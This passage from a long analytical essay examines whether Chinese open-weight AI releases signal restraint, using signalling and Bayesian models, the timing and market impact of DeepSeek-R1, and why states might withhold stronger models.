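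(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is where the rival started.

Real cases will fall in between. If nine in ten restrained states would publish and six in ten ambitious ones would, the same formula gives a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, that a state that publishes is restrained. Publishing is then some evidence of restraint, but a defence ministry would be unwise to plan around it.

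### The commercial objection

The usual objection to reading goodwill into Chinese releases is that they are good business. The strongest evidence for this comes from Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. In March 2024, he said that if he had a leading model, publishing it "would very likely be irrational", according to a translated interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues. He thought companies that were behind might do it to stir things up. By August 2025, Moonshot had published the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and Yang said the decision was partly a belief about technology and partly a market strategy. He said publication would not improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up that trains a specialised legal agent on top of K2.

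Yang's first remark is especially credible because he made it before he had a release to defend, and it doesn't make his later choice look good. It also matches the two examples above, in which publishing hurts a leading state and helps one that is behind.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave a more idealistic account in 2024. He argued that closed models protect a company only temporarily, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said that contributing to it earned the company respect. Liang may well have meant this, but respect is itself a reward, and it helps a company recruit researchers. A rival government would need a reason to think that an ambitious country's developers wanted respect less before it could treat a release as evidence of intent.

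Z.ai opened its models to gain market access. In a 2025 interview cited by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li added that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API."

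Li's point suggests that publishing a model can be credible evidence that a company does not mainly want foreigners' data or the power to switch off their systems. Customers can run a published model on their own servers, so a company with either aim would lose by publishing. A bank or ministry in a third country can use this evidence to judge the risk of using the model, but publication is much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do with a lead in AI.

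Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations for China's releases as a whole:

- Chinese models cost less to train, partly because of distillation and efficient design.
- Releases bring prestige and influence.
- Free models make it harder for American companies to charge for theirs.
- China's state-led financial system can absorb losses.
- Wider use of AI raises demand for things that China sells, including cloud services and solar panels.

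Some of these rest on conflicting assumptions, since the first assumes that openness involves little sacrifice and the fourth assumes a large but bearable one. Kotasthane and colleagues call the strategy overdetermined, meaning that it has more reasons than it needs, and infer that it will probably last. The same fact makes intentions harder for a rival to read, because if any one of several motives would have produced the release, the release is weak evidence for each of them.

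Observers disagree about whether a shortage of computing power is another motive for releasing weights. Cheung and Wang see open weights as a way to make up for American chip controls, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them. They cite Liang's estimate that China has 5% of America's computing power. Kotasthane and colleagues reply that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which has more chips than the start-ups, also publishes the most open models. Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions after it launched K3, which suggests that shortages matter for some companies even if they do not explain Alibaba's releases. A shortage also further reduces what a company loses by letting others host its model, since it cannot serve all its customers itself.

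The commercial objection is powerful, but a profitable release can still be a credible signal. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. In the example, a release that left a restrained state 3 better off and an ambitious state 12 worse off would still distinguish them. The objection succeeds against recent Chinese releases because the motives the founders describe would appeal just as much to companies in an ambitious China.

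### Costs to security

Defenders of the costly-signal reading can reply that governments care about more than revenue. China's leaders prize control, and publication makes a model available to foreign armed forces and criminals. Some Chinese scholars take the danger seriously. Huang Li has proposed a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Chen Bing of Nankai University has suggested security reviews for frontier models and a near-ban on publishing those that bear on national security. On this view, Beijing makes a real sacrifice by tolerating releases, because it gives up some control and accepts a security risk.

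The sacrifice has to be large to count as evidence of restraint. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that it was small, arguing that most people lack the computing power to run the biggest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the power, also has better models. The engineer works for a company that benefits from publishing, but the argument fits CAISI's finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. It applies less well to smaller-scale crime, because a gang can attack a badly protected business with much less computing power.

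To signal restraint, publishing weights would also have to be a greater sacrifice for an ambitious government than for a restrained one, and this is only partly true. A state planning cyberattacks on the United States would lose some surprise by letting American defenders examine its best hacking model. But criminals threaten both kinds of government alike. Damage that the model does in other countries counts as a loss only to a government that cares about foreigners, so it makes publishing a smaller sacrifice for the type that a rival should fear.

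Cheung and Wang add that Beijing sees security benefits in open weights, because ministries, banks and the armed forces can run the models offline on classified data without fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. This explains why officials like having domestic weights, but it does not fully explain why they let companies publish them, since Beijing could ask a Chinese developer for a private copy.

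The security argument therefore makes open releases slightly more credible as a signal of intent at present. It would add more if Chinese models overtook American ones, because the releases would then give the United States capabilities it lacked. China would be giving up a military advantage as well as a commercial one, and an ambitious government would have much more reason to object.

### Which intention a release could show

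Open weights are best suited to showing restraint, in the sense of not seeking an exclusive advantage, because publishing a model ends exclusive access to it. Only a leader can show this intention convincingly, since a state without an exclusive advantage gives up nothing by renouncing it.

Chinese officials more often present releases as a way of sharing benefits with poorer countries. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted as a way to close the AI gap between rich and poor. The benefits are real, and users keep them even if China's motives are selfish. But Cheung and Wang quote the legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards and governance rules. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". An observer would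 learn more about China's motive from its later conduct, such as whether it helped its partners switch between suppliers.

An American official may see China's open releases as an attempt to undercut American companies. The effects are consistent with that, but a low price hurts competitors whatever the seller's motive. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study by OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models, in which the Chinese open models' share of usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. In July 2026 The Next Web described customers' switching to cheaper models as a far bigger problem for OpenAI and Anthropic than the spending caps that companies had tried first. Meta's free Llama models also put pressure on companies that charged for theirs, though Meta had no hostile intent toward the United States. Evidence that Beijing paid developers to publish models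 they would rather have sold would reveal more about intent than lost American sales do.

A release can also suggest indifference to misuse. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage writes that before outsiders could regard a developer as harmless, they would need confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident or enable others to cause one, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it has no plan to do harm. Brundage would also want any change of plan to be visible early enough for others to react. Publishing weights lets outsiders check some of a developer's statements about risk, but it ends the developer's control over how the model is used.

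A release could therefore make a rival less worried about dominance but more worried about recklessness. Developers can ease the second worry by accepting some disadvantage, as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, though the model's safeguards still proved weak. Neither Z.ai's delay nor Moonshot's decision to publish K3 with weak safeguards shows whether the developer wants misuse, tolerates it or has underestimated it.

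### Why friendly intentions are hard to prove

The difficulty also arises outside AI. Yoder argues that states find it systematically harder to show friendly intentions than a willingness to fight. He compares *reassurance*, in which a state tries to persuade another that their goals are compatible, with *coercive bargaining*, in which it exaggerates the conflict between them to win concessions. He finds three obstacles that affect reassurance more.

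Shifts in power make cooperation a less reliable signal of good intent. A rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do when it is strong, because cooperation keeps others from trying to hold it back. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. Its cooperation with American-led institutions could have come from goodwill, but a hostile China would also have cooperated to keep growing. Open releases by a country that is catching up in AI raise the same doubt. If China hoped to dominate the field later, it would gain from spreading its models now and could stop once it was ahead. Power shifts do not make threats less credible in this way, since a rising state that is willing to fight today will usually be more willing tomorrow.

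Another obstacle is that reassurance often harms even an honest sender. A state determined to fight loses nothing by tying its own hands, because it will never face the penalty for backing down. But a peaceful state that cuts its forces to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to all the others. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and hostile states can easily copy the weak ones.

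If an American company published its strongest model to reassure China, it would also be giving the model to Russia, North Korea and every criminal group with enough hardware. Suppose these dangers add 8 to the leader's costs in the earlier example. Publishing would then cost the restrained type 12, more than the 10 it would gain from being believed, so it keeps its weights private just as the ambitious type does. Under these assumptions, Beijing should not treat American developers' refusal to publish their best models as evidence that the United States wants to dominate.

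The remaining obstacle is that a rival may not know which goal an action serves. Yoder compares the problem to an equation with more than one unknown. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping, and the United States cares far more about some of these than others. A state that wants to reassure a rival has an incentive to attribute its worrying actions to goals the rival does not mind. A government can explain an open release as development aid whether it mainly wants to help poor countries, sell cloud services or weaken American laboratories.

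Publics do little to hold their leaders to friendly promises. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking an assurance to a foreign state than for backing down from a threat, or did not punish them at all. If Chinese leaders promised the world continued access to their best models and then withdrew it, the anger would come mainly from foreign users, who would have influence only as long as China needed their business.

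### A model of restraint

Fearon's sender wants to prove that it would fight, whereas the sender in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) wants to prove that it would not use a winning advantage. Patell and Guest imagine that the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every important matter indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but if rivals feared it enough, they might start a war to prevent it.

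In the game, State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses how costly a signal to send. State B sees the signal and either starts a preventive war or waits. If B waits, A acquires the advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that war lowers each side's payoff by 10, and that dominating B is worth 30 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

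Suppose A signals by sinking costs. A restrained A will accept a cost of up to 10, because avoiding war saves it that much. An aggressive A also avoids the war and then collects its 30, so it will accept up to 40. Both types would send a signal that costs 8, and neither would send one that costs 41. There is no cost that only the restrained type would accept. Patell and Guest prove that this holds generally in their model, and that installment costs fail for the same reason.

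Their result shows a weakness in the earlier example, which assumed that being believed was worth 10 to either type. An ambitious state may value a rival's trust more, because it plans to exploit that trust. If being believed were worth 20 to the ambitious leader, a cost of 15 would no longer stop it from publishing, and even a leader's release would not distinguish the two types.

Suppose instead that A ties its hands, so that it would suffer a penalty of 35 for using its advantage against B. An aggressive A would then lose 5 by attacking, so it would rather keep the peace. Both types make the promise and keep it, so B is safe even though it never learns which type it faced. The same holds for reducible costs if A stands to lose enough by attacking. Patell and Guest suggest that A might keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country, where it could use them remotely but would forfeit them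 if it broke its commitment. It is hard to find a penalty that would still matter to a state with overwhelming power.

Patell and Guest do not analyse open weights. Publishing a model differs from their sunk costs because it gives B some of A's capability, whereas money that A burns does nothing for B. That capability could make B harder to dominate. If B could run A's best model, the value an aggressive A places on its remaining advantage might fall from 30 to 5. B would then have less to fear, even though it had learned nothing about A's intentions. A leader's release may therefore reassure a rival more by sharing power than by revealing restraint. For that to happen, B needs the hardware to run the model, and A must not be keeping a much stronger one in reserve.

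Patell and Guest also think their hardest case is probably too pessimistic. A real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain one and whether the country would want to use it. It might need only a little more confidence to decide against war, in which case a gesture that raised its estimate of the chance of American restraint from 50% to 60% could be worth making.

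### Today's model and tomorrow's

A developer that publishes one model can still keep the next one closed. Signaling models usually assume that the sender's type stays fixed, so what a state reveals about itself today remains true later. Patell and Guest drop this assumption. Suppose state A is restrained now but has probability *p* of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage, perhaps because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. If its rival B would lose 100 by being dominated and 10 by going to war, B should wait only if 100*p* is at most 10, so *p* must be 10% or less. Above that level, B would do better to go to war even if it had perfect evidence that A is restrained now.

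Companies have changed how open they are. Z.ai and Baidu moved from closed models to open ones within a couple of years, and Alibaba has moved part of the way from open to closed. Cheung and Wang report that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish their models in full, while managers gave more weight to API revenue. A small shift in influence between engineers and managers at one company could therefore end a policy that foreigners had read as a national commitment.

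Kotasthane and colleagues expect China as a whole to become less open, probably starting in late 2028. They think restrictions would become attractive if the Chinese industry shrank to a handful of large companies that Beijing could coordinate, foreign customers came to depend on Chinese cloud services, and further releases no longer lowered American prices much. They say only the first of these is well under way. They do not expect a sudden ban, but developers might sell access to a new model for six months before publishing it, or require foreign businesses to buy licences for models above a certain level of ability.

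The date is a guess, but the reasoning gives rivals something to watch for. A long record of publishing is some evidence that a developer will continue, but Chinese developers built theirs while they were behind, when publishing brought them customers and they had no lead to lose. If one of them took the lead and kept publishing its best model promptly, it would be doing what Yang called irrational in 2024. That would give foreign governments better evidence of restraint than any number of releases from behind, though they would still have to ask whether the company's decision reflected China's intentions.

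## Timing and political effect: the DeepSeek-R1 release

Foreign analysts were quicker to suspect political staging in DeepSeek's release of R1 than in any other model release. The release, which also convinced Z.ai's leaders to publish their own models, came on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. A week later, alarm about R1 caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose more market value in a day than any company ever had.

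People outside DeepSeek could test R1's weights but couldn't verify the low training cost that people associated with them. The company gave up almost nothing by choosing the release date it did, so a rival had little reason to treat the date as evidence of anything.

### From the preview to the market fall

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer. On 20 November 2024 the company put R1-Lite-Preview on its website. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the preview matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics tests and said that open-source models were "coming soon". The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted that the company gave no date.

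On 26 December DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose model, along with its weights and training cost. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 had learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, so DeepSeek already had a version of R1 by then. DeepSeek built the version it later released on V3's base model, and the main training runs for that version took about 12 days of computing. DeepSeek could probably have moved the release by a few weeks, then, but not by many months.

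R1 came out around noon in Beijing on 20 January, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. That was about 13 hours before Trump took the oath of office in Washington. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and claimed performance on par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and fully released it the month before.

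That afternoon Liang spoke at a symposium in Beijing chaired by Premier Li Qiang. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure in the United States.

By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream interest to 27 January, a week after the release. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart.

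Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that day, erasing $593 billion of its market value, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Other accounts put the loss at $589 billion. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Nukta reported that chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI lost more than $1 trillion in total, and that Nvidia rose 8.9% the next day. A share worth $100 before the fall would have dropped to about $83 and then risen to about $90, recovering less than half of the loss.

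### What the cost figures covered

DeepSeek's estimate that V3's final training run cost $5.576 million alarmed investors. The company had multiplied the hours its chips spent on the run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a slowed-down version that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls.

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's own training cost, $294,000, in September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The January version of the paper had not included the figure, according to CTV News. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down by stage.

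| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: initial training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

People have often misattributed these numbers. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) lists R1's reported training cost as under $6 million. That is about right for V3 and R1 together, but the figure circulating in January 2025 was for V3 alone. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes the opposite mistake, putting the cost of making R1 at $300,000, though the article explains that this is on top of about $6 million for the base model.

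Both figures leave out most of what it takes to become a company that can train such a model:

- The V3 report excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data.
- Before training R1, DeepSeek experimented on a smaller model with a different type of chip, and the $294,000 does not include those experiments.
- A rental price does not show what DeepSeek and High-Flyer spent on hardware. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, estimates that High-Flyer's older A100 chips alone would have cost close to $80 million. An industry estimate quoted by the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* puts total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

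DeepSeek disclosed the first of these omissions in December 2024. Mok found no substantive evidence against the company's figure at the time, but thought DeepSeek had chosen an accounting method that made it look as economical as possible.

Outsiders could check whether the V3 figure was plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in training at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

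6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that total is about 340 trillion calculations per second for each chip. An H800 can theoretically do nearly 2,000 trillion in the low-precision format that DeepSeek used for much of the work, so the claim was within the hardware's limits. But anyone making this check had to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens, and nobody could confirm that number or the hours from the published weights.

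Even allowing for these omissions, DeepSeek's final run was cheap. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compares its cost with the Stanford AI Index's estimates of computing costs for rival models, which were $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In January, many investors instead compared a single training run with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centres. That comparison was less fair, because data centres also serve customers and run experiments, and their owners use them for years.

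### What moved the markets

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that investors reacted mainly to R1's apparent cheapness rather than its abilities. If a company could train and run a leading model for a small fraction of the expected cost, the world might need far fewer AI chips. He compares the fall with the one that accompanied Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 also scored near the top of public rankings, but Moonshot AI charged much more for it and made no comparable claim about training costs.

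| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 in January 2025 as after K3 in July 2026. After R1, the losses fell mostly on companies that supply computing power, while Meta, which also built AI models, gained. After K3, the biggest losers in Taboga's comparison were Chinese companies that sold similar models. This fits his view that investors read R1 as news about the cost of AI and K3 as news of another strong competitor.

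Taboga acknowledges that the comparison cannot prove that view. Both falls came during earnings seasons, and the one in July 2026 also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Z.ai and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025, so nobody knows how their shares would have reacted to R1.

Outsiders could also check whether R1 was cheap to run. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while o1-preview cost $60, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek's price may have been below cost to win customers, but because the weights were available, other firms could run R1 on rented chips and measure the cost of serving it. Investors therefore had some hard evidence that R1 was cheap to use, although they had only DeepSeek's word that it had been cheap to train.

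DeepSeek had published the training figure a month earlier and markets had hardly noticed, so the figure could not have caused the fall by itself. A small budget is alarming only if the resulting model is good. Between 20 and 27 January, users and outside analysts established that R1 was good, and the app's success brought it to the attention of people who do not read technical reports. The open weights let outsiders confirm R1's quality, which made investors take an unverified claim about its cost more seriously.

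Free access to the weights seems to have raised some share prices. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American companies highly exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for general market movements. The gain was larger for firms that were short of money or had confidential information to protect, which are the most likely to benefit from a free model they can run themselves.

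There is no sign that the choice of date affected share prices. American stock markets were closed on 20 January for Martin Luther King Jr. Day, then traded for most of a week before the main fall.

### The case that DeepSeek chose the date for effect

The suspicion that DeepSeek timed R1's release for political effect rests mainly on the date. R1 appeared on the day a new American president took office and DeepSeek's founder met China's second most powerful leader, and the company had at least some freedom to choose another day.

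Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*, reported that analysts saw the month's run of Chinese releases as "coordinated psyops to counter U.S. announcements from the past week". Psyops, or psychological operations, are attempts to influence how an adversary thinks. Ray Wang of Constellation Research called the episode "obviously a psyops". Deepika Giri of the research firm IDC thought it hard to say whether the companies had timed their releases for the Chinese New Year, but argued that China needed to reassert its position after the change of U.S. president and the Stargate announcement.

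R1 was probably not a response to Stargate, because DeepSeek published the model the day before Trump announced the plan. MiniMax, another company on Lim's list, had released its models about a week before that. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL on 27 January, six days after the announcement, but this is poor evidence of a response, because companies cannot build a model in six days and usually plan a launch for longer than that.

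The coming Spring Festival explains the run of releases more simply. The official holiday began on 28 January (Bishop 2025, *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks*) and lasted until 4 February, so Chinese developers had an ordinary reason to finish their work before it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also released major models shortly before the 2026 festival, when there was no American inauguration to respond to. *The Institutional Scaling Law* describes this as Chinese firms timing releases to the holiday, but American companies released several big models in the same six weeks, so the holiday may not explain all of the releases.

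Liang's meeting with the premier was also fairly routine. According to ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates*, it was one of the consultations the government holds each year before finishing its annual work report. Baidu's chief executive had attended a similar one the year before. Eight other people spoke at the 2025 meeting, including a bank executive, an expert on ancient books and an Olympic gymnast. Liang's invitation shows that officials had noticed DeepSeek before R1 came out, but not that they chose when to release it.

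Alternatively, Liang might have chosen the date so that he would have a finished product to show the premier at their meeting. The timing would then have been deliberate but aimed at a Chinese audience. No public evidence favors this explanation over the holiday one, but the possibility shows that an American observer can correctly guess that a date was deliberate and still misjudge its intended audience.

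Researchers have looked for signs of state direction and found little. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank that follows Chinese politics, examined online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind DeepSeek and concluded that no available evidence confirmed them. The government had certified High-Flyer's technology arm as a "high-tech enterprise", but more than 13,000 companies in Zhejiang province received that label in 2023. Mok thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise.

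DeepSeek's behaviour does not look much like a propaganda campaign either. Its leaders had repeatedly said that they lacked advanced chips, and Liang reportedly told Li Qiang on 20 January that American export controls were still a bottleneck. A company trying to convince Washington that the controls had failed would have kept quiet about this. By the time the world started paying attention, DeepSeek had largely gone silent for the holiday.

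Markets took a week to react, which shows that the release date had little immediate effect. The date may still have been chosen for effect, since people who time announcements can misjudge their audience.

### Putting a number on the suspicion

Bayes' rule shows how much a coincidence of this kind should change an observer's mind. The probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking there is a 10% chance that DeepSeek would time a release for political effect abroad. If it did, there is a 90% chance that the release would fall on a politically striking date. If it did not, there is still a 15% chance of this happening by accident. The probability that the date was deliberate is then

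(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.09 / 0.225 = 40%.

The coincidence makes the suspicion four times as likely to be true, but an accident is still the better bet.

The 15% is the weakest number here, because an observer usually learns of a release first and then looks for an event to match it. January 2025 had many such events. The outgoing Biden administration announced new controls on AI chips on 13 January, a law banning TikTok took effect on 19 January, the inauguration was on 20 January, and Stargate was announced on 21 January. The approaching Spring Festival also pushed releases into this period. If a third of the available days would have looked significant to someone, the probability that DeepSeek chose the date for effect falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.30), or 23%.

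An honest count must also include the dates that did not look significant. DeepSeek published V3, with the cost figure that later shook Wall Street, on the day after Christmas, when few American officials or investors were at their desks. Suppose a company in the habit of timing releases for political effect would do so each time. On the original numbers it would miss a striking date only 10% of the time, while a company with no such habit would miss 85% of the time. Adding V3's date to R1's changes the odds that DeepSeek had this habit to

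(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.15) × (0.10 / 0.85) ≈ 0.08,

which is a probability of about 7%, lower than where the analyst started. DeepSeek might have made a special effort for R1 alone, so this calculation probably goes too far. But it shows how much the suspicion depends on looking at one release in isolation.

The starting assumption matters just as much. An official who already puts the chance of political timing at 40% would raise it to 80% after seeing the same coincidence, using the same estimates of 90% and 15%. People who disagreed about Chinese motives before R1 could therefore all reason correctly from its release date and still disagree.

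### Earlier and later coincidences

Officials who start with a high estimate can point to other Chinese technologies that appeared at awkward moments for Americans. On 11 January 2011, China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first publicly known test flight while Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, was in Beijing to improve military relations. When Gates asked President Hu Jintao about the test that day, Hu said it had been planned in advance and was unrelated to the visit. Gates later said that China's civilian leaders had seemed surprised to hear of it.

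If Hu's surprise was real, he had not chosen the date. The air force or the aircraft's builders might have wanted to embarrass Gates, or to embarrass Hu, who was about to make a state visit to Washington. Or they might simply have been ready to fly. Each explanation implied something different about China's intentions, and Gates could not tell from the date which was right.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro raised similar questions in 2023. The company put the phone on sale on 29 August, without a launch event, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. Her department ran the export controls meant to keep Huawei from getting advanced chips. The Canadian firm TechInsights took a phone apart and found an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Chinese internet users circulated mock advertisements showing Raimondo as Huawei's brand ambassador. She later told Congress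 that the timing had upset her, but that she had seen no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers.

Huawei presented the early sale as a celebration of its 100 millionth Mate phone. That does not rule out a political motive, and it is unclear whether anyone in government had a say in the date. The phone itself was much better evidence than the date because, like a set of published weights, it let a foreign examiner confirm a capability without trusting the maker. It had the same limitation as R1, since one phone could not show how many good chips SMIC produced or what each one cost.

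Moonshot AI probably timed its release of Kimi K3 deliberately. According to The Wire China, the company launched the model on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping's appeal for open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) dates the launch to 17 July, the day of the speech. O'Brien (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that the timing was "not likely a coincidence", but did not say who had arranged it.

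The conference is also a huge trade fair. *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) reports the organisers' statement that more than 260 large AI models were making their debut there. If the chance of such a date was 90% with a political motive and 80% without one, an analyst who started with a 10% probability of a political motive should raise it only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or 11%. K3's date was probably deliberate, but it is weaker evidence of a political motive than R1's because the commercial reason for choosing it was so strong.

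None of these cases offers public proof that Chinese leaders chose a date to send a message to Washington. Using them to raise the starting estimate of how likely the next release is to be timed as a message would treat three suspicions as facts. They are also a biased sample. People remember the J-20 flight and the Mate 60 Pro partly because an American cabinet member was in China, while hardly anyone tracks Chinese launches on uneventful days.

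### What a date can add

A well-chosen release date can draw attention to a demonstration that others can verify. If a model appears during a summit, more foreign engineers may download it, and their governments may hear the results sooner. Even this effect is uncertain. R1 came out on one of the busiest news days of the year in the United States and drew wide attention only a week later, when the DeepSeek app became popular.

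The release date adds nothing to an estimate of capability, since R1 would have earned the same test scores if DeepSeek had published it on any other day. The date can add a little to an estimate of intent, because it may show that someone wanted attention. But a government offering technology to the world and one trying to intimidate a rival would both want attention, so a striking date does little to distinguish them.

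Timing can have a larger effect when a company announces a model before publishing its weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights with its announcement, so outsiders could begin checking its claims the same day. Moonshot AI announced K3 on the eve of Xi's speech but published the weights on 27 July, a week after the conference closed. During the conference, foreign officials had only the company's figures and early tests of its online service. The joint American and British assessment came three days after the conference ended. A government can reduce this effect by waiting for the weights before it draws conclusions.

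A release date would be stronger evidence of political purpose if the developer had lost business by waiting for it. A company that finished a model in October and held it until an inauguration in January would lose three months of customers and risk a competitor overtaking it, which few companies would accept for commercial reasons alone. A rival state could detect such a delay only if it knew when the model was ready. For R1, DeepSeek's own papers suggest a wait of a few weeks at most, and the company could easily have spent that time on testing.

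## Showing weaker models while withholding stronger ones

A developer decides what its rivals can measure when it chooses which model to publish. A result in economics suggests that this choice should give it little room to mislead. If developers can prove how strong their models are, rivals should take silence as a sign of weakness, and every developer except the weakest will then prefer to show its evidence. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, using sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

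### Why silence should mean weakness

Suppose a state's best AI model has a strength of 1, 2 or 4, and a rival thinks each equally likely. The state wants the rival to think it as strong as possible. If every state stayed silent, the rival would assume the average, about 2.3. A state with a strength of 4 would do better by publishing proof. Once such states publish, a silent state must have a strength of 1 or 2, so the rival's estimate of it drops to 1.5. A state with a strength of 2 now gains by publishing too. Only the weakest states stay silent, and the rival can correctly rate them at 1 without proof.

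This logic does not hold for AI because it needs three conditions that AI does not meet. The sender must lose little by proving what it has, the observer must know that the sender has something to show, and the sender must want to look strong. Published weights therefore provide only a lower bound on a country's capability, and CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind may not describe everything in China's laboratories.

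A state that publishes a model to prove its strength may also hand the technology to its rival. Suppose publishing lowers the strongest state's payoff by 3, because its model is worth copying, and the middle state's by only 0.2. The strongest state would end up with 4 − 3 = 1 by publishing, so it stays silent. The middle state would get 1.8 by publishing, but it gets 2.3 by staying silent, because the rival then thinks it might be strong. Nobody publishes, and the rival learns nothing. Weaker states can hide their weakness because the strongest state has a good reason for secrecy.

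Unraveling also stops when the observer doesn't know whether the sender has anything to show. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for companies whose investors don't know whether managers have received news. A buyer can be suspicious of a car dealer who won't produce a service record, because every car should have one. A foreign ministry doesn't have the same grounds to suspect a developer that has published one good model, because it doesn't know whether a better one exists. The developer may be hiding a better model, still training one, or out of ideas.

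Finally, a state with strong models may prefer to look weaker than it is. R1's success brought scrutiny to DeepSeek. Within weeks, the Soufan Center (2025) reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through indirect channels. A government that expected each impressive release to bring tighter export controls would have reason to keep its next strong model private.

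A rival cannot easily correct for this incentive, because a state that really has nothing stronger than its published models cannot prove it.

### What states do with secret weapons

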